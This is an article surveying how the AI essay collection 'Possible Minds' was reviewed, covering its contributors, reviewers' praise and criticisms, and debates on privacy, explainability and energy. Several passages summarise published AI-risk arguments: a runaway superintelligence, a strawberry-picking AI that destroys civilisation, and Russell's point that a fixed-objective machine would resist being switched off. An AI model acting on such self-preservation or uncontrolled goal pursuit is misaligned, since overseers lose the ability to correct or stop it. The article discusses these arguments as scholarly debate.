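# How John Brockman's "Possible Minds" (2019) Was Reviewed and Criticised

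## What is "Possible Minds", and who wrote it?

*Possible Minds: Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI* is a collection of essays on artificial intelligence. John Brockman, an American literary agent, commissioned and edited them. Penguin Press published the book on 19 February 2019 and a paperback a year later, according to the publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *Possible Minds* (2019). Twenty-five people wrote one essay each. Most are scientists, many of them famous, and they disagree about how dangerous AI is and what sort of danger it poses. Later arguments over the book are largely about whom Brockman invited and what he asked them to do.

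### Brockman and Edge.org

In 1973 Brockman founded his agency, which specialises in science and serious non-fiction. His official biography, Edge's *John Brockman*, describes a second career bringing scientists together. In the 1980s he ran the Reality Club, a New York discussion group whose members presented rough drafts and expected the others to challenge them. He set up the non-profit Edge Foundation in 1996 and its website, Edge.org, in 1997. From 1998 to 2018 Edge asked its circle of scientists and writers one question a year, and Brockman turned the short answers into books. According to the biography, he has edited forty-five books, including *Possible Minds*. He promoted what he called the "third culture", scientists who explain their work directly to the public and so take over a role that literary intellectuals once held.

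Edge had covered AI before. Its question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?", and nearly 200 people replied, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

The agency and the foundation worked closely together. The New Republic's *Jeffrey Epstein’s Intellectual Enabler* called them sibling organisations and argued that no other literary agency mixed its clients with billionaires, artists and journalists as much. Kirkus Reviews, which publishes short reviews for booksellers and librarians, usually before a book comes out, made the milder point that when a leading science agent who also publishes Edge asks prominent thinkers for an essay, they "are not inclined to refuse".

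The magazine's title refers to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. BuzzFeed News examined Edge's tax filings for 2001 to 2017 and found that foundations linked to Epstein gave $638,000 of the roughly $857,000 that Edge received in donations. Edge also earned about $1.48 million from book contracts, which would have covered its basic running costs but not its conferences and travel as well. Epstein's last recorded gift came in 2015, before work on *Possible Minds* began, and nothing in the filings connects his money with the book. The press took up the story after Epstein's arrest in July 2019, five months after the book was published. This may be why the philosopher Evan Selinger (2019), in a late review titled *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, called Brockman the "controversial" creator of Edge.

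### From the Deep Thinking Project to the book

Brockman's introduction describes how the book began. Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025) reproduces the introduction in a pre-publication manuscript, then still titled "Deep Thinking", that the US House Oversight Committee released. In September 2016 some of the future contributors met at a hotel in Washington, Connecticut, and began what Brockman named the Deep Thinking Project. Dinners and discussions followed in London and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, along with a public event at London's City Hall. Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* lists among the participants the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) had done much to make AI risk a public subject, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Neither wrote an essay for the book.

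The common starting point was Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication by feedback in animals and machines. In feedback, a system measures the result of its action and uses that measurement to correct its next one. James Watt's governor, for example, reduced the flow of steam to an engine when it ran too fast. The composer John Cage gave Brockman a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) in the mid-1960s. Brockman also owned a first edition of Wiener's more popular book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), but did not read it until the spring of 2016, a few months before the Connecticut meeting. He found it shockingly prescient.

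The contributors to *Possible Minds* disagree about which of Wiener's two fears matters more. One was that a small group of people could use machines, which were "helpless by themselves", to increase its control over everyone else. Dennett (2019) made that phrase central to *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* Wiener expected businesses to exploit the new techniques without restraint. He thought a "threatening new Fascism" might rely on a machine for governing, and that democracies might turn authoritarian in resisting authoritarian states. "We must cease to kiss the whip that lashes us," he wrote. Under pressure from colleagues, he issued a milder edition in 1954, without the original closing chapter.

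Wiener also feared that a learning machine might make decisions people would not have made or would not accept. Selinger notes that Wiener dwelt at length on Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned to play far better than Samuel did.

Brockman may not have held his essayists firmly to Wiener, although Selinger describes Wiener's concerns as the volume's guiding question. Brockman wrote in his introduction that he had commissioned essays "with or without references to Wiener" and left the choice to each participant. Kirkus found that most of them still "nod respectfully" in Wiener's direction. Brockman also gave the essayists Wallace Stevens's poem "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird", which the book's subtitle echoes, and the parable of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Both encourage partial views, so Brockman probably did not want a joint answer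 to Wiener.

### The terms of the debate, and AI in early 2019

The contributors argue about several kinds of AI, most of which did not exist when they wrote. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognising faces or playing Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly all of those tasks. Those who worry about superintelligence often call it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

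The control problem is the problem of keeping a highly capable AI system acting as its makers and users intend. One approach is value alignment, which means making the system's goals match what people want. An answer to Edge's 2015 question, reprinted by Gizmodo, called for more research on the control problem and gave the transfer of human values to software as an example. Selinger retells a thought experiment of Elon Musk's that shows why this could be hard. People set an AI to pick strawberries, and it keeps redesigning itself to do the job better until it covers the planet with strawberry fields and destroys civilisation. The AI does this without malice, because its goal leaves out nearly everything people care about.

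In early 2019 all working AI was narrow. Programs had beaten the world champions at chess and Go, and others could make fake recordings that were very hard to detect. Yet Dennett still treated IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as a landmark for the field, though he remarked that it was "not good company". In a comment for a conference that Edge held in September 2018, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman warned that the field was moving so fast that statements about what AI "cannot do" went out of date almost at once.

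### The twenty-five contributors

The publisher's advance description of *Possible Minds* named three contributors as deeply concerned about the threat from AI (Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn) and three who took a very different view (Rodney Brooks, Daniel Dennett and Steven Pinker). Most of the other nineteen do not fit on either side. Brockman (2019) put a short statement from each essay under its title in the table of contents, which makes the positions fairly easy to compare.

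Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, feared superintelligent machines with badly specified objectives. Such a machine would have a strong motive to preserve itself, since it could not achieve its objective if it no longer existed. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to work out in advance what could go wrong. He did not think alignment with an owner's goals would be enough, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would do whatever its owner wanted, with no moral compass of its own. Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype, was the bleakest of the three. He thought further progress could set off a runaway process that would probably kill everyone. He found the usual worries about unemployment and biased software "stunningly parochial" by comparison, in effect ranking Wiener's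 fear about machines above Wiener's fear about people.

Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, rejected both fears. He saw no reason why an intelligent system must become power-hungry, and disagreed directly with Russell on this point. He also trusted open societies to resist the misuse of technology through argument, law and custom. David Deutsch, a quantum physicist at Oxford, argued that misconceptions about AGI, including how it might be created, come from misconceptions about human thinking and origins.

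Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, accepted that AGI is possible in principle but thought that nobody should build it. "We're making tools, not colleagues," he wrote, and he saw the present danger as people mistaking the tools for thinking agents and trusting them too much. He proposed licensing the operators of such systems, as pharmacists and crane operators are licensed, and requiring them to pass an exam in finding a system's weak points before they could use it. He opposed artificial agents partly because they are invulnerable. A person can suffer for breaking a contract, but a machine whose software has been copied loses little when its owner dismantles it, so nobody has reason to trust its promises.

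Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, was also worried. He wrote about companies that use impenetrable contracts to strip people of their privacy, and he judged the result more pernicious than anything Wiener had imagined. So at least two of the publisher's three dissenters were worried about what people and companies do with AI.

Several computer scientists wrote about technical problems. Judea Pearl of UCLA complained that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large numbers of examples, usually gives the right result but offers no clue to what has gone wrong when it fails. This is a complaint about explainability, the degree to which people can find out why an AI system gave a particular output. The historian George Dyson was more pessimistic, arguing that a system simple enough for people to understand will never be intelligent. Tom Griffiths of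 Princeton argued that a machine needs a good model of human behaviour before it can infer what people want. Anca Dragan of Berkeley argued that engineers must include people in the formal definition of the problem an AI system solves. Both essays relate to value alignment, though the publisher does not list either author among the alarmed contributors. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, discussed a common weakness of learning systems, which can settle on a solution that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. He argued that living things get stuck in the same way, so the weakness does not make AI unlike life.

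Others looked at institutions. W. Daniel Hillis, a designer of parallel computers, described corporations and nation states as existing superintelligences, part human and part machine, whose aims can diverge from their creators' interests. Alex "Sandy" Pentland of MIT asked how people and AI could form a shared culture that still feels human. Peter Galison, a Harvard historian of science, thought the legal, ethical and economic questions about algorithms had become almost endless.

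Other contributors wrote about the long-term future, some of them optimistically. The physicist Frank Wilczek thought machines would keep their present advantages over natural intelligence, while people would lose theirs. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, wanted less discussion of humans against machines and more of the rights of every kind of sentient mind. Neil Gershenfeld of MIT expected machines that make things and machines that think to converge. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who was then president of the Royal Society, attributed much of the fear of AI to the belief that intelligence is what makes humans special. Stephen Wolfram, founder of the software company Wolfram Research, considered human immortality inevitable in some form.

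The remaining five wrote about children, art and Wiener himself. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, suggested that programmers could learn from how small children learn. Hans Ulrich Obrist, artistic director of the Serpentine Gallery in London, reported contemporary artists' doubts about AI's promises. Caroline A. Jones, an art historian at MIT, wrote about artists in the cybernetic tradition whose work deals with lifelike behaviour that AI could not yet reproduce. The historian David Kaiser found many of Wiener's arguments closer to the nineteenth century than to the twenty-first, partly because Wiener never fully accepted Claude Shannon's idea of information as bits without meaning. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2019), who wrote the opening chapter, called Wiener's 1950 book both prescient and wrong. He thought cybernetics succeeded brilliantly as engineering but failed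 when Wiener extended it to human society.

### Format and extracts

Kirkus said the essays run roughly seven to fifteen pages each and contrasted them with "the usual Brockman tidbits", the brief answers that fill the annual-question books. A few run longer, and the contents pages, scanned by the Czech library site obalkyknih.cz, show about nineteen pages for Wolfram's closing chapter. Brockman introduces each author himself, mixing reminiscence with summary. Before Lloyd's essay, he recalls visiting Lloyd and the physicist Heinz Pagels in 1988, two weeks before Pagels died on a hike with Lloyd. He then reveals that Lloyd, who points out that robots still cannot tie their own shoes, advises expecting less of deep learning.

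*Wired* ran Dennett's essay on publication day, and *Slate* ran Lloyd's on 28 February. According to Long Now, a San Francisco foundation that promotes long-term thinking, *Medium* published Dyson's and Church's. None of these four extracts came from the three contributors whom the publisher had presented as most alarmed, although one of the three, Russell, appeared on stage with Brockman, Brooks and Gopnik at a Long Now event on 25 February.

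## What did reviewers praise, and what did they find missing from the essays?

The first reviews came out about four months before the book. They were short notices for booksellers and librarians, and most praised the book's breadth. The more serious objections came in the summer of 2019, when a technology journalist and a computer scientist reviewed it for more specialised readers.

### The trade reviews

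Publishers Weekly, the American book trade magazine, reviewed *Possible Minds* on 15 October 2018 in fewer than 200 words. The unsigned reviewer liked the "wide range of disciplines" and found "a host of novel ideas", among them Church's suggestion that people who use modern technology are already "transhumans" by Stone Age standards. The reviewer also liked the explanations of deep learning, generative adversarial networks (in which one network produces fakes and another tries to catch them) and inverse reinforcement learning (in which a system observes behaviour and works out the goal behind it). Citing this mixture of theory and practice, the reviewer called the book "enlightening, entertaining, and exciting reading".

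According to the same review, the contributors disagree on the answers but agree that the major question is what dangers AI might present. This overstates their agreement, since Kaiser wrote about two rival ideas of information and Gopnik about what programmers could learn from children, and neither topic is mainly about danger.

Carl Hays (2018) reviewed the book in the December issue of *Booklist*, the American Library Association's review magazine. To show the book's breadth, he contrasted Lloyd and Pearl, who in his account think AI's built-in limitations make fears of robot domination mostly unfounded, with Tallinn, who points out that machines do not need air and so could destroy the environment that people depend on. The contrast is useful, but Hays wrongly called Pearl a physicist and probably made him sound too reassuring, because a system that fails without giving any clue to the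 cause can be both limited and dangerous.

*Choice*, which reviews books for academic libraries, recommended the collection to all readers. Its reviewer, G. Mick Smith of Rowan College, thought the essays balanced direct warnings with more optimistic analyses, and attributed their conversational tone to the contributors' earlier exchanges. Smith also praised a warning from Freeman Dyson, who has no essay in the book. He may have confused the physicist with his son George, who wrote one of the essays. Such slips are small, but they suggest that the short notices are better evidence that the book was varied and readable than that its arguments were sound.

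Publishers Weekly found novel ideas in the book, but Kirkus Reviews noted that most of the essays examine some aspect of AI that numerous editors, including Brockman, had already covered. Both may be right, since an idea that is new to a general reader can be familiar to someone who regularly reviews AI books. The Kirkus reviewer also wrote that Wiener feared powerful men and failed to predict that the technology itself might become the main worry. This overlooks Wiener's warnings about machines that learn.

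The Kirkus review ends by joking that the question of whether AI will do good or bring disaster is close to being "a dead horse", though people go on beating it. For readers "who want to join the fun", the reviewer could recommend no better starting point. On its page of praise, the publisher left out the dead horse and replaced "who want to join the fun" with an ellipsis, so that readers in general "will not find a better introduction than this book". The recommendation is genuine, but the edit made a wry compliment sound solemn. The edited line also suited the sales copy, in which Penguin Random House (2020) called the book "an ideal introduction" and its collision of opposing perspectives "salutary and exhilarating". The cuts to the Publishers Weekly review, by contrast, did not change its meaning.

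### The first reviews after publication

Rich Lord (2019) reviewed the book for the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* on 23 February, four days after publication. He found plenty "to worry about", to get excited about and to mull over. Wiener had written in 1950 that "the choice of good and evil knocks at our door", and Lord sorted the essayists by whether they thought that choice was still open or already made. He reported that several thought AI equal to the human brain was two to four decades away. He explained that computers could already win at a defined task but could not perceive the world through senses or conceive a broader purpose as people do.

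Lord's headline was about whether humans would matter in an age of sentient machines. In its article *Possible Minds?*, Mind Matters News (2019), a website sceptical of thinking machines, objected to that emphasis. Wiener's main concern had been the harm people could do to one another with AI, and the site cited China's surveillance and its persecution of the Uighurs as a current example. It called Brockman's contributors a more eclectic group than the experts in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), but wanted a discussion of whether human-like AI might be impossible because reasoning is not calculation. Pearl and Lloyd do discuss limits, but their doubts about current methods are much weaker than a claim of impossibility, and Dennett accepts outright that general AI is possible in principle.

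### Cukier's review in Foreign Affairs

Kenneth Cukier (2019), a technology journalist, reviewed the book at much greater length in *Ready for Robots?*, an essay for the international politics journal *Foreign Affairs*. He began in 1955, when John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were planning the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Cukier, they chose the new term partly to avoid inviting Wiener, who had his own term, "cybernetics", and whose company they dreaded.

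Cukier valued the book for the choices it presented to readers. He reported Pinker's argument that the worst scenarios are self-refuting, because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. Cukier largely agreed, and thought it misguided to commit substantial resources to preventing an out-of-control AGI. But he also wanted designers to build safety in from the start, because the early internet's engineers had created a major vulnerability by leaving out strong security.

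Cukier also described Russell's alternative, "provably beneficial AI", meaning systems that have a clear main purpose but remain uncertain about what people want and learn more by observing them. Dyson, in his essay, calls provably good AI a myth. Publishers Weekly quoted Dyson's line, but neither it nor Cukier pointed out that the line conflicts with Russell's plan.

Edge (2019) quoted two passages from Cukier's review on its news page on 11 June. One called the book "a fascinating map of AI's likely future", and the other praised its respect for the human mind and humility about the mind's limitations. The publisher used the same two passages. They are far apart in the review, and between them Cukier wrote that one important subject was almost entirely missing from the book and another was "poorly treated". Nothing in the quotation is false, but someone who saw only the publicity would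 not know that the review was mixed.

### Privacy against accuracy

Cukier found that the essays lacked a discussion of how to weigh privacy against efficiency and accuracy. AI systems generally perform better with more data, but privacy laws often discourage people from collecting and using it. He granted that strict limits may seem wise when companies and countries take all the personal data they can and pay little attention to misuse, but argued that society might want to reconsider those limits if they made medical diagnosis less accurate.

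The contributors did write about privacy. Brooks condemned companies for taking it away, and Selinger reports that Pinker accused tech prophets of imagining only the most extreme surveillance state. Neither passage discusses what people might give up to keep their data private, so Cukier's complaint seems fair.

His own account of the trade-off between privacy and accuracy is rather simple, though. The people who lose privacy may not be the people who gain accuracy. A hospital can train a system on one group's records and use it to diagnose another group, and records collected for medicine can end up with an insurer. The same accuracy can also sometimes be reached with less loss of privacy, for example when several hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its records on its own computers.

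### Explainability against performance

Cukier also complained that many contributors praised transparency as a value in itself but none grappled with its drawbacks. He treated transparency as a separate problem from biased data, which can lead to unfair decisions about loans or prison sentences. A competent authority could at least begin to deal with bias by inspecting the system. For him, deep learning raised the harder question of whether anyone can know how the system works at all.

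Cukier used the example of recognising a cat to explain why neural networks are hard to understand. Engineers give the network many labelled pictures rather than telling it to look for whiskers, and it adjusts itself until its early layers respond to edges, later ones to shapes, and still later ones to finer features. Its answer depends on so many interacting calculations that retracing them is practically infeasible. He thought the most obscure systems also perform best, and he proposed the name "Dyson's Law" for Dyson's remark that no system can be both understandable and intelligent. He gave no measurements to support this, and the difficulty of understanding today's networks does not prove that every capable system must be impossible to understand.

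Cukier illustrated the stakes with an imagined test for a fatal disease. A patient's chance of an accurate diagnosis is 90 per cent without AI and 91 per cent with an AI system that nobody can explain. He asked whether society would really condemn one person in every hundred to death because it could not explain how the system would have saved them. But he added that if doctors use the system, nine people in a hundred may feel that "an inscrutable golem" has misdiagnosed them.

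The arithmetic supports a weaker claim. Wrong diagnoses fall from ten in a hundred to nine, but an error leads to a death only if the test misses a case that treatment would have cured. Some errors are false alarms, in which a healthy person is told they are ill. Suppose that 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. The errors might then be divided as follows.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors | Accuracy |
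|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI system | 20 | 80 | 100 | 90% |
| With the AI system | 30 | 60 | 90 | 91% |

Here the opaque system is more accurate but misses ten more people with a fatal disease. With other numbers, it would miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, and so save more lives than Cukier's example implies a one-point gain normally would. The accuracy figure alone is not enough to determine which system saves more lives.

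A net gain of one could also mean that the system corrects six of the old errors in every hundred patients and introduces five new ones. Doctors may know roughly which patients the old method gets wrong, but they would find the new errors harder to detect because the system gives no reasoning for them to check. And if it had learned to recognise a particular hospital's scanner instead of the disease, it could score 91 per cent in trials and do much worse elsewhere.

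Cukier's position still has a good deal in its favour. Doctors cannot always explain their own judgements, and they use some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show that patients do better with them. A careful trial of the AI system that counted missed cases and deaths separately could justify its use in the same way. The disagreement is then about whether the trial's results will hold for the next hospital's patients, and explanations are valuable partly because they help doctors judge that.

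Cukier was only partly right that the book neglects all this. In the extract that Long Now published, Dyson points out that his own law has a loophole, because people can build something without understanding it. He concludes that the relationship with true AI will always be "a matter of faith, not proof". Cukier raised almost the same worry when he asked whether AI would require people to trust a higher power that they cannot question. Dyson, at least, thought that intelligent machines would necessarily lack transparency, and he was not recommending it.

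Dennett came closer to a practical answer. He accepted that even experts may have good reason to trust a powerful system over their own judgement, including in life-or-death decisions. He proposed making manufacturers reveal the kinds of question that a system cannot responsibly answer, much as drug advertisements list side effects, with heavy penalties for overlooking flaws. Operators could then use a system they did not fully understand, provided they knew where it was likely to fail. Cukier described Dennett's licensing scheme with approval, but thought it hard to say where the obligation should stop. He wrote that self-driving cars clearly needed such rules, but that requiring an official to approve every line of YouTube's recommendation code would go too far. The book therefore offered one way of living with opaque systems, but it lacked the comparison Cukier wanted, of how much performance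 people should give up for an explanation.

That question is still open in 2026. Developers have mostly chosen performance, and nobody can fully explain why a leading model produced a particular answer.

### Energy

Indrė Žliobaitė, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, reviewed the book in the research journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2019. In her one-page review, *AI minds need to think about energy constraints* (Žliobaitė, 2019), she raised a physical limit that Cukier had not discussed. She cited Church's comparison between IBM's Watson, which needed 85,000 watts to win *Jeopardy!*, and a human brain, which runs on about 20.

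That is a ratio of 4,250 to one. Lord had used the same figures in Pittsburgh, and Dennett writes in his essay that Watson used thousands of times more energy than a brain. Other estimates of Watson's power use differ. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, put it at about 80 kilowatts. Malik (2018), in *AI needs power lots of it*, repeated a figure of 200 kilowatts from Kaushik Roy of Purdue University, which would make the ratio 10,000 to one. Roy also gave figures of 15 kilowatts for Deep Blue at chess and 300 for AlphaGo at Go. The gap is very large on any of these estimates, but its exact size is uncertain.

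The comparison is between the rates at which the brain and Watson use energy while running. It leaves out what it took to build Watson and the years a person spends learning. Counting those years would still favour the brain. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which Watson, at 85,000 watts, would use in about 41 hours.

The book's contributors had not overlooked energy, since the numbers were already in the book. Dennett used the energy comparison as one sign of how far Watson was from a mind. It also bears on the runaway process that Tallinn feared, because a machine that needs thousands of times a brain's power cannot multiply quickly unless somebody supplies the electricity. This would probably slow such a process but not prevent it, since engineers can make machines more efficient, and the brain shows that a great deal of intelligence is physically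 possible on 20 watts.

Energy use has since become a common objection to AI. Scientific American's *AI Needs to Be More Energy-Efficient* warned that AI could add to the climate crisis unless developers find better ways to power it. The electricity demand of data centres is still a problem in 2026.

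## How narrow was the range of contributors and views?

Cukier criticised the book for neglecting some topics. Three other reviewers, who had little in common, criticised its choice of contributors.

### Women, Americans and Cambridge, Massachusetts

*A Plus*, the magazine of the Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants, reviewed the book in July 2019. The reviewer thought it "instructive and only mildly disconcerting" for an accountant wondering about the future of the job, but described its perspective as overwhelmingly American and male. The reviewer correctly noted that women wrote only three of the twenty-five essays. The three women are Anca Dragan, Alison Gopnik and Caroline A. Jones.

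The reviewer called the small number of women a shame because some of them had the most illuminating things to say. Dragan pointed out that a self-driving car shares the road with pedestrians and other drivers, and that somebody has to decide how to combine these people's values when they conflict, a difficulty the usual description of value alignment leaves out. Gopnik wrote that "natural stupidity" could do far more damage than AI, and saw little basis for either the apocalyptic or the utopian picture of machines replacing people. Three essays are too few to show that more women would have made it a different book, and one of the men, Griffiths, wrote about a problem close to Dragan's. The reviewer argued from the quality of the women's essays, which seems the right basis for the criticism.

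A shortage of women in AI research does not explain the figure very well. Many of the contributors were not AI researchers, and Brockman could choose people from physics, genetics, history and art. Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* kept much closer to the field, yet six of its twenty-three interviewees were women.

None of these reviewers counted the contributors by institution. The notes that Brockman published with the table of contents give these totals:

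| Post listed in the notes | Contributors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Lloyd, Brooks, Wilczek, Tegmark, Kaiser, Gershenfeld, Pentland, Jones | 8 |
| Harvard | Pinker, Galison, Church | 3 |
| Berkeley | Russell, Dragan, Gopnik | 3 |
| Other American universities | Pearl, Dennett, Griffiths, Hillis | 4 |
| British institutions | Deutsch, Ramakrishnan, Obrist | 3 |
| No university or similar post | Dyson, Tallinn, Anderson, Wolfram | 4 |

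Fourteen of the twenty-five contributors, including all three women, came from three universities. This count includes Brooks, who had retired from MIT, and places Church only under Harvard, though he also held a joint Harvard–MIT chair. Twelve contributors had posts in or around Boston, counting Dennett, whose university is a few miles from Harvard. Nobody listed a post in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

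The label "American" fits where the contributors worked better than where they came from. At least ten came from other countries, including Tegmark from Sweden, Tallinn from Estonia, Dragan from Romania and Ramakrishnan from India. The group was therefore less uniform than the Hong Kong reviewer implied, though six of those ten had built their careers in the United States.

The complaint about China is more specific. According to *A Plus*, the book has nothing on AI research at Tencent or Alibaba, or on Beijing's 2017 plan to build a domestic AI industry worth nearly $150 billion and lead the world by 2030. The book does mention a Chinese company, though only by name. The review quotes Hillis listing Baidu with six American companies among the corporations that control the most powerful AI.

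The gap weakens Hillis's argument. He warned that corporate machines would become "more powerful and autonomous than nation-states". China was the obvious challenge to that prediction, since its government was setting targets for the whole industry. Two other reviewers raised China. Mind Matters cited its surveillance, and Selinger wrote that competition with China could push the United States towards surveillance technologies, such as facial recognition, that override constitutional protections.

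### A wide range of professions

Mind Matters News called Brockman's group more eclectic than Ford's and noted that only three people appear in both books. Calling the group eclectic is fair as far as professions go, since few books on AI in 2019 included a geneticist, an art historian and the director of a London gallery. Selinger disliked much of the collection but found Jones's chapter interesting for its account of how artists can recall "paths not taken" in technology, and valued Obrist's argument that artists help people look at AI critically.

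None of the contributor notes describes an economist, a lawyer or a political scientist, although many of the essays discuss jobs, regulation or the state. Edge lists the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the novelist Ian McEwan as speakers at the Possible Minds conference of September 2018, but neither wrote an essay for the book. McEwan published *Machines Like Me*, a novel about a humanoid robot, in 2019. Selinger said that Brockman should have made political economy a priority and that the book covered speculative fiction too little.

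### Shared premises and different conclusions

The contributors had similar careers but still disagreed. The journalist Kelsey Piper, reviewing the book for *Vox*, found that experts disagreed about almost everything. The Hong Kong reviewer, writing for accountants, picked out a disagreement about their jobs. Ramakrishnan expected a large fraction of white-collar jobs, including accounting, to disappear. Pinker thought AI would help accountants by taking on work they lack the time or ability to do, such as sorting millions of transactions.

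The contributors overlap in their assumptions. Tegmark, Wilczek, Dennett and Deutsch want very different futures, but each takes it for granted that a machine could in principle think. Tegmark treats intelligence as information processing by moving particles, and knows of no physical law that would stop people from building machines more intelligent than themselves. Wilczek goes further and calls natural intelligence a special case of artificial intelligence. Dennett opposes building artificial colleagues but accepts that they are possible. Deutsch criticises other people's ideas of how AGI might come about, but does not say that it is impossible.

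The Mind Matters reviewer objected to this and wanted a discussion of whether human-like AI is possible at all. The site is published by the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, which holds that human minds are exceptional. That position explains why the reviewer noticed the omission, but the omission is real. Brockman could have found a contributor to argue the point. The physicist Roger Penrose, who believes that human understanding exceeds what any computer can do, had appeared in Brockman's *The Third Culture* in 1995.

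The site's argument for its view is weak. It quoted Eric Holloway, a computer engineer, who said AlphaGo Zero needs about 10 trillion operations a second to choose its moves, compared with an estimated 50 for a human player. The site suggested that a gap this large raises the question of whether the two are doing the same thing at all. But 50 operations a second can only describe conscious thought, since billions of neurons are active in a brain at any moment, while the figure for the machine includes everything its chips do. Even a fair comparison would leave the main question open, because two methods can require vastly different amounts of computation and still solve the same problem.

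AI systems now do a lot of work that most people in 2019 would have called reasoning, so the site's claim is hard to defend as a prediction about what machines can do. Philosophers still dispute whether machines understand anything, so the claim remains arguable in that sense.

Brockman did put the question "Is Superintelligence Impossible?" to an audience. Pioneer Works' *On Possible Minds* announced that Dennett and the philosopher David Chalmers would discuss themes from the book under that heading at an arts centre in Brooklyn. The choice of speakers rather supports the complaint of narrowness, because neither was likely to answer yes. Chalmers had already argued in print that superintelligence is a serious possibility.

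Contributors can repeat each other without agreeing, though to readers the two may feel the same. In May 2019, a Goodreads reviewer suggested that the collection should have been called something like "The Norbert Wiener's Cybernetics Book Club". The reviewer thought the best essays were those that strayed from Wiener, and had tired of hearing how AlphaGo learned to play Go. One reader's boredom is weak evidence, but it does show a drawback of the assignment, which is that contributors who went on to disagree often had to begin by explaining the same things.

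### Did the contributors underplay corporate power?

Selinger, who teaches at the Rochester Institute of Technology, reviewed the book in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in October 2019, together with *Exhalation*, a story collection by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who did not contribute to *Possible Minds*. Selinger used Chiang's work to argue that Brockman's contributors worried about what machines might want and gave too little attention to the companies that make them.

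Pinker's essay annoyed Selinger most, and he called its optimism about rational argument in open societies "decidedly Pollyannaish". He thought Pinker had caricatured people who warn of a surveillance state by assuming they imagine only total monitoring and the suppression of all dissent. Selinger pointed instead to *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union. Stanley was concerned that cameras, which ordinarily store pictures for somebody to look at later, can now be connected to deep-learning systems that analyse images in real time and alert the authorities to anyone they class as suspicious. The amount of surveillance is then no longer limited by the number of people available to watch.

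This is a good answer to the claim that only extremists worry, but it is less successful against Pinker's confidence in open societies. Selinger's own examples of a proper response are the bans on facial recognition software in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, which elected city governments passed after public argument. Pinker could cite all three in support of his view. Selinger would reply that the two sides in those debates disagreed about what a rational response was, so somebody also needed the courage to act while critics called the bans a panic. The three bans probably show that democracies can resist in some places, but they are weak evidence of whether resistance keeps pace with the technology.

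Selinger disagreed with Tallinn about priorities. Tallinn had conceded that debates about unemployment and biased software "can be valuable" but called them parochial compared with the end of biological life. He feared that a superintelligent AI with a far larger footprint than humanity's would make the environment uninhabitable. Selinger answered that governments and corporations will make an immense number of decisions about AI long before any such machine exists, if one ever does, and that those decisions create the conditions in which AI becomes dangerous.

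Tallinn's ranking by stakes makes sense if the two sets of problems are unconnected. But Tallinn himself noted that technology companies have an incentive to deny the risks, and described big corporations as "nonhuman machines that pursue their own interests". On that account, corporate power could help cause the catastrophe he fears, so a plan to prevent it should include a way to restrain companies. Selinger found none in the essay. Tallinn put his hope in spreading the message about AI risk among the political and business elite, which Selinger thought as naive as Pinker's faith in ideas.

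Selinger took his explanation of why technologists think this way from Chiang. In a 2017 article, Chiang reconsidered Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation in pursuit of a trivial goal. He observed that technology start-ups wish they could grow exponentially and destroy every competitor, and concluded that billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they behave that way themselves. Selinger found a similar idea in Tegmark's warning that a perfectly obedient superintelligence would carry out its owner's goals with "ruthless efficiency".

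This may be right about the psychology of some executives, but it does not show that the fear is mistaken, since people can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons. Russell's argument about self-preservation applies to any machine with a fixed objective, even if no ruthless founder is involved. His remedy, which builds restraint into the machine, also fits badly with Selinger's title, which accuses technologists of failing to see moderation as a virtue. A robot that is uncertain about what people prefer gains from letting a person switch it off, because the person will do so only to prevent something unwanted.

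Three of the essays count against Selinger's general charge. He quoted Brooks on the "legal mumbo jumbo" of terms-of-use contracts, and credited him with seeing that Wiener had shown the moral leadership now required when he criticised corporations and the military and refused their money. He did not mention Hillis, who wrote directly about for-profit corporations controlling the most powerful AI and designing it to serve their own goals. Chiang's comparison between companies and runaway machines is close to Hillis's thesis. Selinger also left out Dennett, who wanted the law to hold accountable anyone who encourages people to trust an AI system more than it deserves, a rule that would apply to companies first of all.

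The Hong Kong reviewer in *A Plus* thought most contributors were mainly worried that malicious operators would misuse the technology, whereas Selinger put the control problem at the heart of "a great many" essays. The statements Brockman printed under the essay titles don't strongly support either reading. Russell's and Tallinn's are plainly about machines that escape control, while Brooks's and Hillis's are about the power of organisations or harm already done. Most of the statements are about something else, such as children, information, art or the nature of intelligence.

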